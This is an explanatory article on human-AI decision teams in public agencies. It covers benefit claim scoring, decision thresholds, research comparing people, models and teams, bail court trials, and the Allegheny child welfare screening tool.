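# Human-AI decision teams in public administration

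## What a human-AI decision team in a public agency is

A human-AI decision team consists of at least one official and at least one model that both contribute to a decision about a case. A model here is software trained on data to score, sort, draft or act. The case may be a claim for housing benefit, a report that a child is at risk, a restaurant due for inspection or a tax return that may deserve an audit. GovLoop's *The Rise of Human-AI Decision Teams in Government*, a post on a website for public servants, uses the phrase for settings where algorithms find patterns, predict and recommend, while people check the output, apply policy and law, and make the final decision. The roles are usually listed this way, but the list doesn't specify how many cases the official sees, how long she has for each, what she may do when she disagrees, or how anyone would notice if the new arrangement worked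 worse than the old one.

### One claim from arrival to decision

Suppose a woman who works part-time in a warehouse applies online for housing benefit and declares her monthly earnings. Ordinary software checks that she has filled in every field and opens a file. A model trained on several years of claims that investigators had checked then gives her claim a score of 0.31. A score is the number a model assigns to a case, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is. Here it estimates how likely the declared income is to be wrong. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its estimates match how often the outcome occurs, about 31 in every 100 claims with this score contain an error.

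The agency has set a threshold of 0.25. Any claim that scores above it gets a flag, which sends the claim to an official. A claim at 0.12 would have gone straight to payment. The woman's claim goes to a reviewer, the official who examines a case with the model's output available. In this office, the reviewer is a caseworker. He sees that the tax record shows higher earnings than the form does and asks for payslips, which show that she cut her hours in March and that the tax record is out of date. He approves the claim. His decision counts as an override because it differs from what the model's output suggested.

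The flag was a false alarm, meaning that the model flagged a case it should have let through. A miss is the opposite error, in which the model fails to flag a case it should have flagged. Suppose the next applicant hides a second job and scores 0.09. The agency pays the claim, nobody opens the file, and the mistake goes unnoticed unless a later check finds it. Caseworkers therefore see false alarms every day but hardly ever see misses. A lower threshold would catch some of the misses, but it would also produce more false alarms and give each caseworker more files. A higher threshold would do the reverse. No threshold can eliminate both errors as long as the scores of correct and incorrect claims overlap.

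Two members of the team never open the woman's file. The analyst, who builds, tunes or interprets models for others in the agency, chose months earlier which old claims the model would learn from. The model could only pick up the kinds of error that earlier investigators had found in those claims. The accountable official is the person or office that answers for the decision in law and to the public, here the head of the benefits office, whose name is at the bottom of the letter. Somebody also chose the cutoff of 0.25, which determined how many honest claimants would have to find their payslips. Whether the analyst or the head of the office makes that choice depends on how the agency is organised, not on the software.

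Real agencies use the same arrangement on a much larger scale, which changes how it works. FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs the large public health insurance programmes, handles 4 to 5 million claims a day with about 250 models that screen for suspicious billing and roughly 500 fraud investigators. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per investigator per day. Investigators, lawyers and the inspector general's office spend hours together on the cases ranked highest. Investigators look at almost none of the others, and the models in effect make that selection.

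### Where the team begins and ends

A decision team stops short of full automation. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands came to automate speeding fines. A camera photographs the number plate, police clerks enter the data, and a central collection agency's computers generate the fine and send it out. Under the older system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing, but the newer law fixes the amount whatever the circumstances. An official first looks at the case only if the driver appeals.

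Ordinary office software, such as a word processor, a case database or a web form that rejects a missing date, falls outside the definition. Software that applies rules to cases is harder to classify. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) separates hand-coded systems, whose decision rules people wrote, from systems that learned theirs from data. It divides the learned systems into models whose logic people can read, models whose logic they cannot, general-purpose systems such as large language models, and agentic systems that carry out actions. A lawyer can compare the rules in a hand-coded benefit calculator with the statute before the first claim comes in. A learned model instead applies regularities that nobody wrote down, and only a clerk who works with such a model belongs to a decision team as defined here. Hand-coded rules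 can still be unfair. The paper gives the example of a rule that refuses benefit after six months of continuous unemployment and so may exclude women on maternity leave.

In doubtful cases, a rough test is whether the decision could have come out differently if the model's output had changed, and whether it could have come out differently without the official. If either answer is no, there is no team. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation within seconds fails the second part, whatever the organisation chart shows. The legal version of this test is meaningful human involvement. An office that runs a decision team can still decide some cases automatically, as the benefits office did when it paid the claim at 0.12 without anyone's judgement.

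Official counts do not make these distinctions, so they measure something broader. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, published its 2025 inventory of AI uses in April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the total as 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports growth of nearly 70% for the same inventory. The smaller rate is consistent with a higher 2024 count of 2,133, which appears in FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Some of the growth also reflects changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the increase to fuller reporting, including research projects that it had previously left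 out.

The total also excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and about 9% of its entries are systems that agencies have already retired. Only 1,818 of the uses had reached a pilot or deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial software in bulk instead of listing each use, unless the use is "high-impact". Canada's first register, announced in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), has over 400 systems from 42 institutions, also ranging from early research to full operation. Governments clearly use a great deal of this software, but neither count measures how many decisions about people now pass through both a model and an official.

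### What an agency owes that a firm does not

A benefits office has to decide every claim it receives, including claims from people whose circumstances don't fit the form well, and those people cannot take their claims to a competitor. A bank, by contrast, can stop lending to a group of customers whose loan applications its model handles badly.

The agency also has to base its decisions on law. Bovens and Zouridis, writing mainly about continental Europe, divide this requirement into three parts: administrative action must have a foundation in law, the law must supply a standard for its content, and the administration must apply that law. A housing benefit statute might set an income limit, but it is unlikely to mention resemblance to earlier claims that went wrong. The agency can therefore ask to see the woman's payslips because of her score of 0.31, but it can't refuse her claim on that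 basis.

The duty to give reasons leads to the same conclusion. Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires agencies to explain consequential decisions to the people affected, so that they can contest them. A claimant can use a document to dispute "Your income was above the limit in April", but not "Your claim scored 0.31". If she disputes the decision, the agency must be able to reconstruct it. Dutch law makes an objection procedure inside the agency mandatory, and after that the citizen can go to an administrative court without a lawyer. Someone then has to establish, perhaps months later, what information the caseworker had and why he decided as he did.

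Models look most attractive for the duty of treating like cases alike. A model gives the same data the same score every time, whereas a caseworker's judgment can vary from day to day. But a model that learned from unequal treatment in the past can repeat it just as consistently. Bovens and Zouridis add that even a perfectly consistent system becomes arbitrary if it is too rigid to allow for special circumstances.

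Some private firms also have to explain refusals, so the difference is partly one of degree, but it still affects what counts as good performance. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, FedTech reports, an automated system helped cut the average processing time for benefit claims from 141 days to 81. The department's accuracy was 94% by issue and 83% by claim. One claim can raise several issues, and a veteran waits for the whole claim, so the lower figure is probably closer to what claimants experience. Ryan Gallucci of the Veterans of Foreign Wars told a congressional hearing that quality should matter more than speed.

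### Where the idea comes from

The question of how to divide work between people and machines predates today's software. In 1951, a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts wrote a report on air traffic control that listed what each does better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. It gives people six advantages: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. It gives machines five: responding quickly and applying controlled force, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively and calculating, and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list assigns each function to whichever side performs it better.

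Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and parts of its 1951 list are now out of date. The group judged people better at perceiving patterns, storing and recalling masses of information, and reasoning from examples, but a model that has learned from a million old claims now does a version of each. Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods, whose argument de Winter and Dodou recount, objected to the whole method. They rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths that a designer can swap in and out, because automating one part of a job changes the rest. For example, a caseworker who used to read every claim and now reads only flagged ones may lose her sense of what a normal claim looks like. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a broad theory of why automation happens, which is that machines take over the functions they perform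 better. That seems fair, but it doesn't much help someone designing a particular office.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked a narrower, testable question: whether an expert or a formula predicts better when given the facts about a person. The earliest comparison came from a public agency, the Illinois parole board, which published a study of 3,000 parolees in 1928. For each man, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favorable or unfavorable to success. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a good share of the cases undecided.

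*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with statistical ones by 1954, and that the statistical method did at least as well in every one. Their later tally covers 136 studies. The formula clearly won in 64, the two were about level in 64, and the expert won in 8. A clear win meant a gap roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula did this well even though the experts had more information in most of the studies. The subjects range from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy, so only part of the evidence comes from public agencies.

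All of these studies compared a person with a formula, and none tested a caseworker who could see the formula's score. Grove and Meehl rejected practitioners' claim that they used both methods and that the two complement each other. They argued that somebody still has to combine a given set of facts about a person either by judgement or by formula. This is a problem for decision teams, because adding an official to a good formula could make the prediction worse. The best answer is that prediction is only part of the official's job. In the invented case, the caseworker obtained a payslip that was not in the data, and no method of combining the existing facts would have produced it.

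Bovens and Zouridis shifted attention from accuracy to power. They started with street-level bureaucrats, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for officials who deal directly with citizens and have real freedom to decide what to grant or impose. Such officials once awarded Dutch student grants. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department turned down a student after seeing him arrive by car.

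The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s the officer could accept or reject the computer's proposal, but in practice pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer produced the decisions. A person assessed a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy and the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which nobody handles individual cases.

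Discretion moved to the people who designed the system, since they had to decide what vague terms in the law meant. The designers of the student grant system, for example, built one interpretation of the travel expense rules into the algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected it. Both Dutch systems ran on written rules. Designers have more discretion with a learned model, because they also choose the past cases it learns from and the threshold. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and thought that laws with an if-then structure would be far easier to automate than laws that tell an official to weigh several interests.

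In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that most errors arose where officials relied too heavily on an expert system that gave them incomplete support. Bovens and Zouridis wondered whether the screen-level stage might therefore be the worst of the three. A decision team is deliberately placed at that halfway stage, so it needs a better design than the one the Dutch grant officers ended up with.

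*AI-augmented government transformation* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, 2025) discusses the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused many citizens of fraud, and argues that examinations of such cases often concentrate on improving the algorithm and neglect the practices around it. A 2021 proposal from organisation design, the study of how organisations divide and coordinate work, offers a way to correct this. It treats the person and the algorithm as a small organisation whose goal is to produce a decision. Designing that organisation means choosing how to break the decision into tasks and who does each one. It also means choosing how to coordinate the work through the information each member receives, the rewards, and the handling of exceptions.

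Such an organisation can do better than either member alone because each specialises, or because both judge the same question and their errors partly cancel. The proposal sorts the possible arrangements by which of these they rely on. It also notes that both members learn from experience, and that how they divide the work affects what evidence each can learn from. In the benefits office, caseworkers check only the claims that the model flags. If the analyst trains the next version on their findings, the training data will include plenty of evidence about people like the woman from the warehouse but none about the man with the second job.

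## Deciding whether a team will beat the person or the machine alone

An agency considering a model can leave the decision to its caseworkers, give it to the model, or have caseworkers decide with the model's output in front of them. Grove and Meehl's 136 studies compared people with formulas but did not test the two together. More recent experiments do, and whether their results favour decision teams depends on what the team is compared with.

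### Better than the person, or better than both

Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 old claims and knows which ones misstated the applicant's income. Caseworkers who judge the claims without the model get 70% of them right. The model alone gets 80% right, and caseworkers who can see its score get 76% right. The office can truthfully say that the model prevented 60 errors, but using the model alone would have prevented another 40.

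In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for a team that does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for a team that does better than either the person or the machine alone. Synergy is more commonly called complementarity. The office has augmentation but is four points short of complementarity.

The team loses those four points in cases where the caseworker and the model disagree. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right in each such case. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 56% of claims (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6%. They disagree on the remaining 38%, with the model right on 24% of all claims and the caseworker on 14%. If the team accepts every answer the two share, its 76% consists of those 56 points plus 20 of the 38. That is a success rate of 53% on the disagreements,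 hardly better than tossing a coin. Always siding with the model would gain 24 of the 38 points, or 63%, so caseworkers have to pick the right side more often than that for the team to beat the model. If they always picked correctly, the team would reach 94%. This ceiling is lower when errors overlap more. If the caseworkers got wrong every claim that the model got wrong, the team could not exceed 80%, however well they chose between the two answers.

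### What the experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (Hedges' g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and this loss is small by the usual conventions. The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but that gain may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which the team beats the person.

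Teams showed a loss of 0.27 on tasks where participants chose among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain comes from only 34 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Approving a claim or picking a restaurant to inspect is a choice among fixed options, so the loss is more relevant to most decisions in this field.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered even more. Where people outperformed the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are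 good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust themselves. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, which fits this explanation because the team's result then depends on how well the person can tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

The average is a poor forecast for any particular office because nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The experiments were also published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested older kinds of model. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI systems, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect. One might have read that as a sign that the loss was fading.

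A later synthesis weakens that reading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Teams beat people alone by an effect size of 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks on their work. The synthesis also leaves out simple predictive models, so it is more relevant to software that drafts or advises than to a score like the benefits office's. Only 54 of its 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The rest could show that the AI helped people, but not that people made the AI's results worse.

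### What happened in a bail court

Participants in this research were often crowdworkers, students or doctors, but courts provide some of the best evidence on officials. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between releasing an arrested person on a signature and demanding cash bail. A points-based tool, the Public Safety Assessment, turned age and criminal history into risk scores and a recommendation. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the recommendation in each of 1,891 cases.

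The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see the recommendation and in 24% when the judge did, so the judge paid it some attention. But seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the tool alone would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, a general-purpose language model that the researchers also tried. The judge therefore seems to have been the stronger member of the team, which was associated with a team gain in the pooled experiments, but there was no gain here. The data are interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

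Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on courts and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They separate three questions that debates about such tools tend to merge: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge who has it decides better. A tool that predicts well may still be no better than a judge, and one that predicts better than a judge may still not improve the judge's decisions.

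One tool's result also doesn't carry over to another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a more elaborate algorithm on bail cases and simulated the results if it had made the decisions. It could have cut crime, mostly failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges in that study had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Since one bail algorithm looks worse than the judge and another looks considerably better, an agency has to test the model it means to use.

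### The conditions for complementarity

A team can beat both the person and the machine alone when each has information the other lacks, their errors differ, and someone can tell which to trust on a given case.

*Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) works out, for managers in firms, what information the person and the model must each have for a team to do better than either alone. The paper offers theory rather than field evidence, but its reasoning also applies to a benefits office. Mathematical theorems show that, given a large body of recorded data, some neural network can in principle predict from it at least as well as any other method, including the human mind. In theory, then, a caseworker who has only the same records can add nothing, though in practice the agency may never find that network. The model can't help either if the records are too thin to support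 anything better than a guess. A combination is promising only when the records are informative and the caseworker also knows something that isn't in them, as with the payslips that showed the warehouse worker had cut her hours.

Different information helps because it tends to produce different errors. Suppose a claimant really earns 300 euros a week, the caseworker estimates 280 and the model 340. The average, 310, is closer than either. Had the caseworker said 320, the average would have been 330, and the office would have done better to listen to the caseworker alone. An identity that Choudhary and colleagues use covers both cases:

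squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates

The members' squared errors average 1,000 in both cases. The spread of their estimates is 900 in one case and 100 in the other, so the squared error of the averaged estimate is 100 in the first and 900 in the second. Averaging therefore beats the typical member whenever the estimates differ, but it won't necessarily beat the best one.

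Officials rarely know exactly how good a model is, and this makes the condition on errors stricter. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a person who has an estimate of her own, sees the AI's, and is sure only that the AI's accuracy lies within some range. If she knew its accuracy exactly, any new information in its estimate would help her. If she doesn't, she can count on an improvement, across the whole range, only when

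c < s × n

Here c is the largest plausible covariance between the official's errors and the AI's, s is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the official's estimates that is noise. If s is 0.5 and n is 0.4, the condition holds for c up to 0.2. For a more reliable official whose n is 0.1, the limit falls to 0.05. The condition always holds if the official's and the AI's errors run in opposite directions, provided the AI's estimate is at least somewhat informative. Meeting the condition ensures only that the team does better than the official alone, which is easier than beating the better of the two.

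Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts of social science experiments with those of GPT-5, a 2025 language model, and found that the errors had a correlation of 0.22. On a general forecasting benchmark the correlation was 0.96. That figure is somewhat suspect, because the human forecasts scored worse than answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would have. Instructing the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation, but only one of the instructions they tried made it negative, and on only one of the two datasets. No comparable measurement exists for benefit claims, but a model that has learned from earlier investigators' findings will probably share some of their blind spots, which would make the condition harder to meet.

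Officials seem to fail most often at the remaining condition, knowing whom to trust. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release people whose case files mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge, while the unsuccessful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. With only 62 judges, this evidence is suggestive, but it implies that an official with information the model lacks must also know whether that information matters.

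### Whether better models make the person redundant

Models keep improving, while caseworkers mostly don't, or improve more slowly. Suppose the model in the benefits office reaches 95% accuracy while the caseworkers stay at 70%. If their errors are unrelated, only 3.5% of all claims will be ones that the model gets wrong and the caseworkers get right. The caseworkers would then have to pick the right side in 89% of disagreements, up from 63%, to avoid doing worse than the model alone.

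Dell'Acqua found in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their own performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. A team may therefore do best with a weaker model, because a very good one gives people little reason to stay alert. This evidence is about hiring, and public agencies may differ. But where the only question is what the recorded facts predict, the argument for removing the person is strong and will get stronger.

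Of the arguments for teams, the one that better models can weaken most is that people have private information. Choudhary and colleagues counted what a job candidate said in an interview as information that only people could use, and they left generative AI out of their analysis. A language model can now read a transcript or a claimant's letter, so some of that information is no longer private. Even a better model can't learn from a payslip that nobody requested. If software requests it, the caseworker's advantage shrinks to what she sees on a home visit or what a claimant will tell only another person. Agencies should also be sceptical of officials' own accounts of what they know, given how few of the bail judges made good use of their private information.

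Better models do less to weaken the argument that people are needed to weigh a decision's aims. A sentencing judge considers just punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of another offence, so a more accurate forecast of reoffending doesn't settle how severe a sentence should be. Better models don't settle where a benefits office should set its threshold either, but the head of the office can decide that once for everyone. The need to weigh aims therefore supports having a person on each case only where the law tells officials to consider individual circumstances.

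A person's right to be heard doesn't depend on how accurate the decisions are. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's own institutions, entitles people to be heard before an individual measure that would affect them adversely. A claimant with such a right may put her side before the office refuses her, even if the model is right 99 times in 100. Legislators and courts would have to decide whether a conversation with software could ever count as a hearing, however accurate the software is. The right covers only adverse decisions, so it is no argument for having a caseworker review a claim that the office is about to pay in full.

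Where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept judging a team by whether it does better than the person alone. They add that a person may be worth keeping if she catches rare but very serious errors, even at some loss of average accuracy. In the invented office, the team makes 40 more errors per 1,000 claims than the model alone. An agency that never tests the model alone cannot know how much accuracy it loses by involving a person.

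### Running the comparison

Vaccaro warns in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) that many organisations may be overestimating how well their current systems work. An agency can check much of this on past cases before committing to a system.

The benefits office would draw a random sample of closed claims and investigate every one, including those the model would have let through. The model must not have trained on any of these claims. Two randomly chosen caseworkers would then review each file with the outcome removed, one with the model's score and one without it. This would give results for people, model and team on the same cases. The sample has to be large because, with 200 files, chance alone can shift the gap between results of 76% and 80% by about 8 points either way. With 1,000 files the margin is still about 3.6 points, or somewhat less if the analyst compares the results case by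 case.

Overall accuracy can mislead. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that predicts nobody will is right more than 95% of the time. The office should therefore count false alarms and misses separately and decide how bad each is relative to the other. Suppose the model's 200 errors are 150 false alarms and 50 misses, and the team's 240 are 90 false alarms and 150 misses. The model makes fewer errors, but the team is preferable if a false alarm is more than 1.67 times as bad as a miss. Ben-Michael and colleagues did the same calculation for Dane County. For failures to appear in court, the judge alone was the better choice if a needless demand for cash was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed no-show. Below that ratio the results were inconclusive, and the data did not favour the tool alone at any weighting they tried.

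Some agencies cannot find out whether every past decision was right. If a judge demanded cash bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released on a signature. The Dane County researchers got around this by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The errors they could not observe were demands for cash from people who would have behaved well without it. The number of these errors equals the number of people who would have behaved well on a signature, minus those who were released that way and did. Random assignment makes the share who would have behaved well the same in both groups, apart from chance differences, so it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The researchers could therefore measure the difference between the judge alone and the judge with the tool, even though they could not measure either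 error rate. For the tool alone, the method gives only upper and lower limits.

Next the office should list the information caseworkers say they rely on. For each item, it should record whether the model has it, whether a caseworker could get it in time, and whether it led to the right answer in cases where the caseworker and the model disagreed. A test on old files understates what caseworkers can do because they can't phone the claimant, but they can at least write down what they would have asked for.

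If the team does no better than people alone, as in Dane County, the agency can save the cost of the model. Automation is the better choice if the model beats the team, the records contain the information that matters, and the law permits it, though perhaps only for approvals. A team makes sense if it beats both the person and the model, or if the law requires a person and the team does better than that person would alone. With results of 70, 80 and 76, accuracy alone doesn't justify a team at the benefits office. But if the office's list shows that most of the caseworkers' correct overrides relied on payslips, it could request payslips with every flagged claim and run the test again.

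## Dividing the decision into detection, prediction, judgement and authority

A decision can be divided into four parts. Detection is noticing that a case needs attention. Prediction is estimating what is true of the case or what will happen next. Judgement is deciding how good or bad each possible result would be, and authority is the right to commit the agency to one of them. An agency can change one part of the process and leave the rest alone only once it stops treating the decision as a single act. For example, if the benefits office requests payslips with every flagged claim, it changes how it gathers information but not the model's estimate or the caseworker's final say.

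### Stages of work and types of task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An influential earlier scale rated whole systems on a single line with ten levels, where more automation always meant less human control. Rating each stage separately allows the level of automation to differ between stages. In the benefits office, software gathers the form and the tax record and the model analyses them, but a caseworker chooses what to do about a flagged claim, and software then sends the money. For the claim that scored 0.12, machines handled all four stages.

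A change at one stage affects the others. The caseworker who approved the warehouse worker's claim asked for payslips because he saw a tax record that did not match her form. If the software had gathered only the form, he would have seen no mismatch to ask about, although his authority to decide would have been the same.

An agency can decide who should do each part by returning to the 2021 proposal from organisation design, which also sorts tasks by who does them better. Machines do some tasks, such as recognising handwriting, at least as well as people. People are better at others, and the proposal gives the example of judging a job applicant's integrity. Where neither is clearly better, both can do the same task and combine their answers. A task that seems to need a person can often be split. For example, software can read the applicant's CV even if a person has to judge her integrity.

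According to the proposal, tasks will move towards the machine as technology advances, though poor data or changing conditions may keep some in the pooled group. An agency should therefore sort its tasks using recent test results and repeat this periodically. The model beat the caseworkers in the invented test, so estimating from the file alone whether income is wrong is now a task for the machine, though getting a nervous claimant to explain why her hours changed probably isn't.

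Assigning tasks to people or AI based on who performs them better works only when a task has a right answer to score against. An office can't, for example, use tests on old claims to decide how many honest people it should inconvenience by asking for payslips in order to catch one mistake.

### Prediction, judgement and the cut-off

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) distinguishes prediction from judgement with the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The bank has to predict how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. It also has to work out how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and how bad it would be to let a thief through, which the paper calls judgement. The same distinction applies in a benefits office.

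In their model, a safe action always yields S. A risky action yields R if it turns out well and r if it turns out badly, where R > S > r. At first, the decision-maker doesn't know which payoff the risky action yields in each situation, and she has to spend time finding out. If she would choose the safe action without further information, even a perfect prediction has no value on its own, because she learns which situation she is in but not what to do about it. She therefore still chooses the safe action. A prediction becomes valuable when she also applies judgement, partly because she only has to think through the situation that has arisen.

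The same payoffs give a rule for when to act. Let p be the probability that acting is right, for instance that a claim really does contain an error. Let b be the gain from acting rightly compared with leaving the case alone (R − S), and c the cost of acting wrongly (S − r). The expected gain from acting is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p × (b + c) is greater than c, so the rule is

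act if p > c / (b + c)

If the head of the benefits office values catching an error four times as much as avoiding a needless check, then b = 4, c = 1 and the cut-off is 1/5, or 20%. The expected gain from checking the warehouse worker's claim, which scored 0.31, is 0.31 × 4 − 0.69 × 1 = 0.55. For the man who was hiding a second job and scored 0.09, it is −0.55. Given what it knew, the office was right to check her claim and not his, although both decisions turned out badly.

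The rule can also be used to infer the value judgement behind an existing threshold. The office's actual threshold of 0.25 makes sense if catching an error is worth three needless checks, even if nobody there ever said so. An analyst who keeps the default of 0.5 found in much software has in effect decided that catching an error is worth no more than one needless check. The accountable official should make that decision, because it balances public money against claimants' time. The analyst can help by showing her how many people each threshold would affect.

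Each action needs its own cut-off. Stopping a claimant's payments during an investigation could leave her unable to pay the rent. If c is 12 for that action and b is still 4, the cut-off is 75%. A score of 0.31 therefore justifies asking for payslips but not suspending payments. The rule assumes that the scores are well calibrated, that b and c are about the same for everyone, and that the office has enough caseworkers to check every claim above the cut-off.

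Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can supply judgement. A current language model will suggest values for b and c if an analyst asks, but the head of the office is still responsible for using them. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), an earlier paper, ties judgement more closely to the difficulty of writing down an objective. It finds that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less, and that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Once the office has written down b and c for ordinary claims, software can apply them thousands of times. A caseworker's judgement is still valuable when the standard values clearly don't fit, such as when a claimant faces eviction next week.

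### Predicting the wrong thing

The rule fails if p is the probability of something other than what the agency cares about. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to help staff decide which hotline calls about child neglect to investigate. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American civil liberties group, explains that the tool estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home and place them in foster care within two years. The tool converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20. A score of 18 or more for anyone in a household with a child under 16 leads to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it.

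The county wants to know about harm to children, but the tool predicts removal, which is the county's own action. The two overlap because agencies usually remove children they believe to be in danger, but much harm is never recorded. The data count a child as a success if nobody noticed the child or if the child stayed in a dangerous home. If the county removed a child without good reason, that counts as a correct prediction of risk. The tool can also help cause the outcome it predicts, since a high score leads to an investigation, which can lead to removal. The ACLU audit therefore questions whether anyone can measure the tool's errors properly.

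Allegheny County defends its tool on grounds of accuracy. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page reports that two outside academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time. Greater accuracy is a good reason to prefer the tool to a worse predictor of the same outcome, but a weaker reason to think that it finds the children in most danger. A Colorado tool described in *Better Together?* (2025) also shows workers the chance of removal within two years.

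The effect of a poor stand-in depends on how the agency uses it. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the screening tool with Hello Baby, another Allegheny programme, which predicts placement in foster care by age three and uses the result to offer families early support at three levels. The paper concludes that Hello Baby is a better match between what the model can do and what the county wants. The screening tool would need excellent performance to avoid harm, and the data are unlikely to support that. In the cut-off rule, c is much smaller when a mistake leads to an unneeded offer of help than when it leads to an unneeded investigation.

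Past decisions can distort a model even when the agency records the right outcome. Suppose 100 families have similar files. The agency investigated and helped 60 of them, and 6 later came to harm. It left the other 40 alone, and 16 of those came to harm. A model trained on all 100 will estimate the risk at 22%, but a screener needs to know the risk if she leaves the next such family alone, which is 40%. With a cut-off of 30%, the model's estimate would lead her to close a case that she ought to open, because the help given to past families lowered that estimate.

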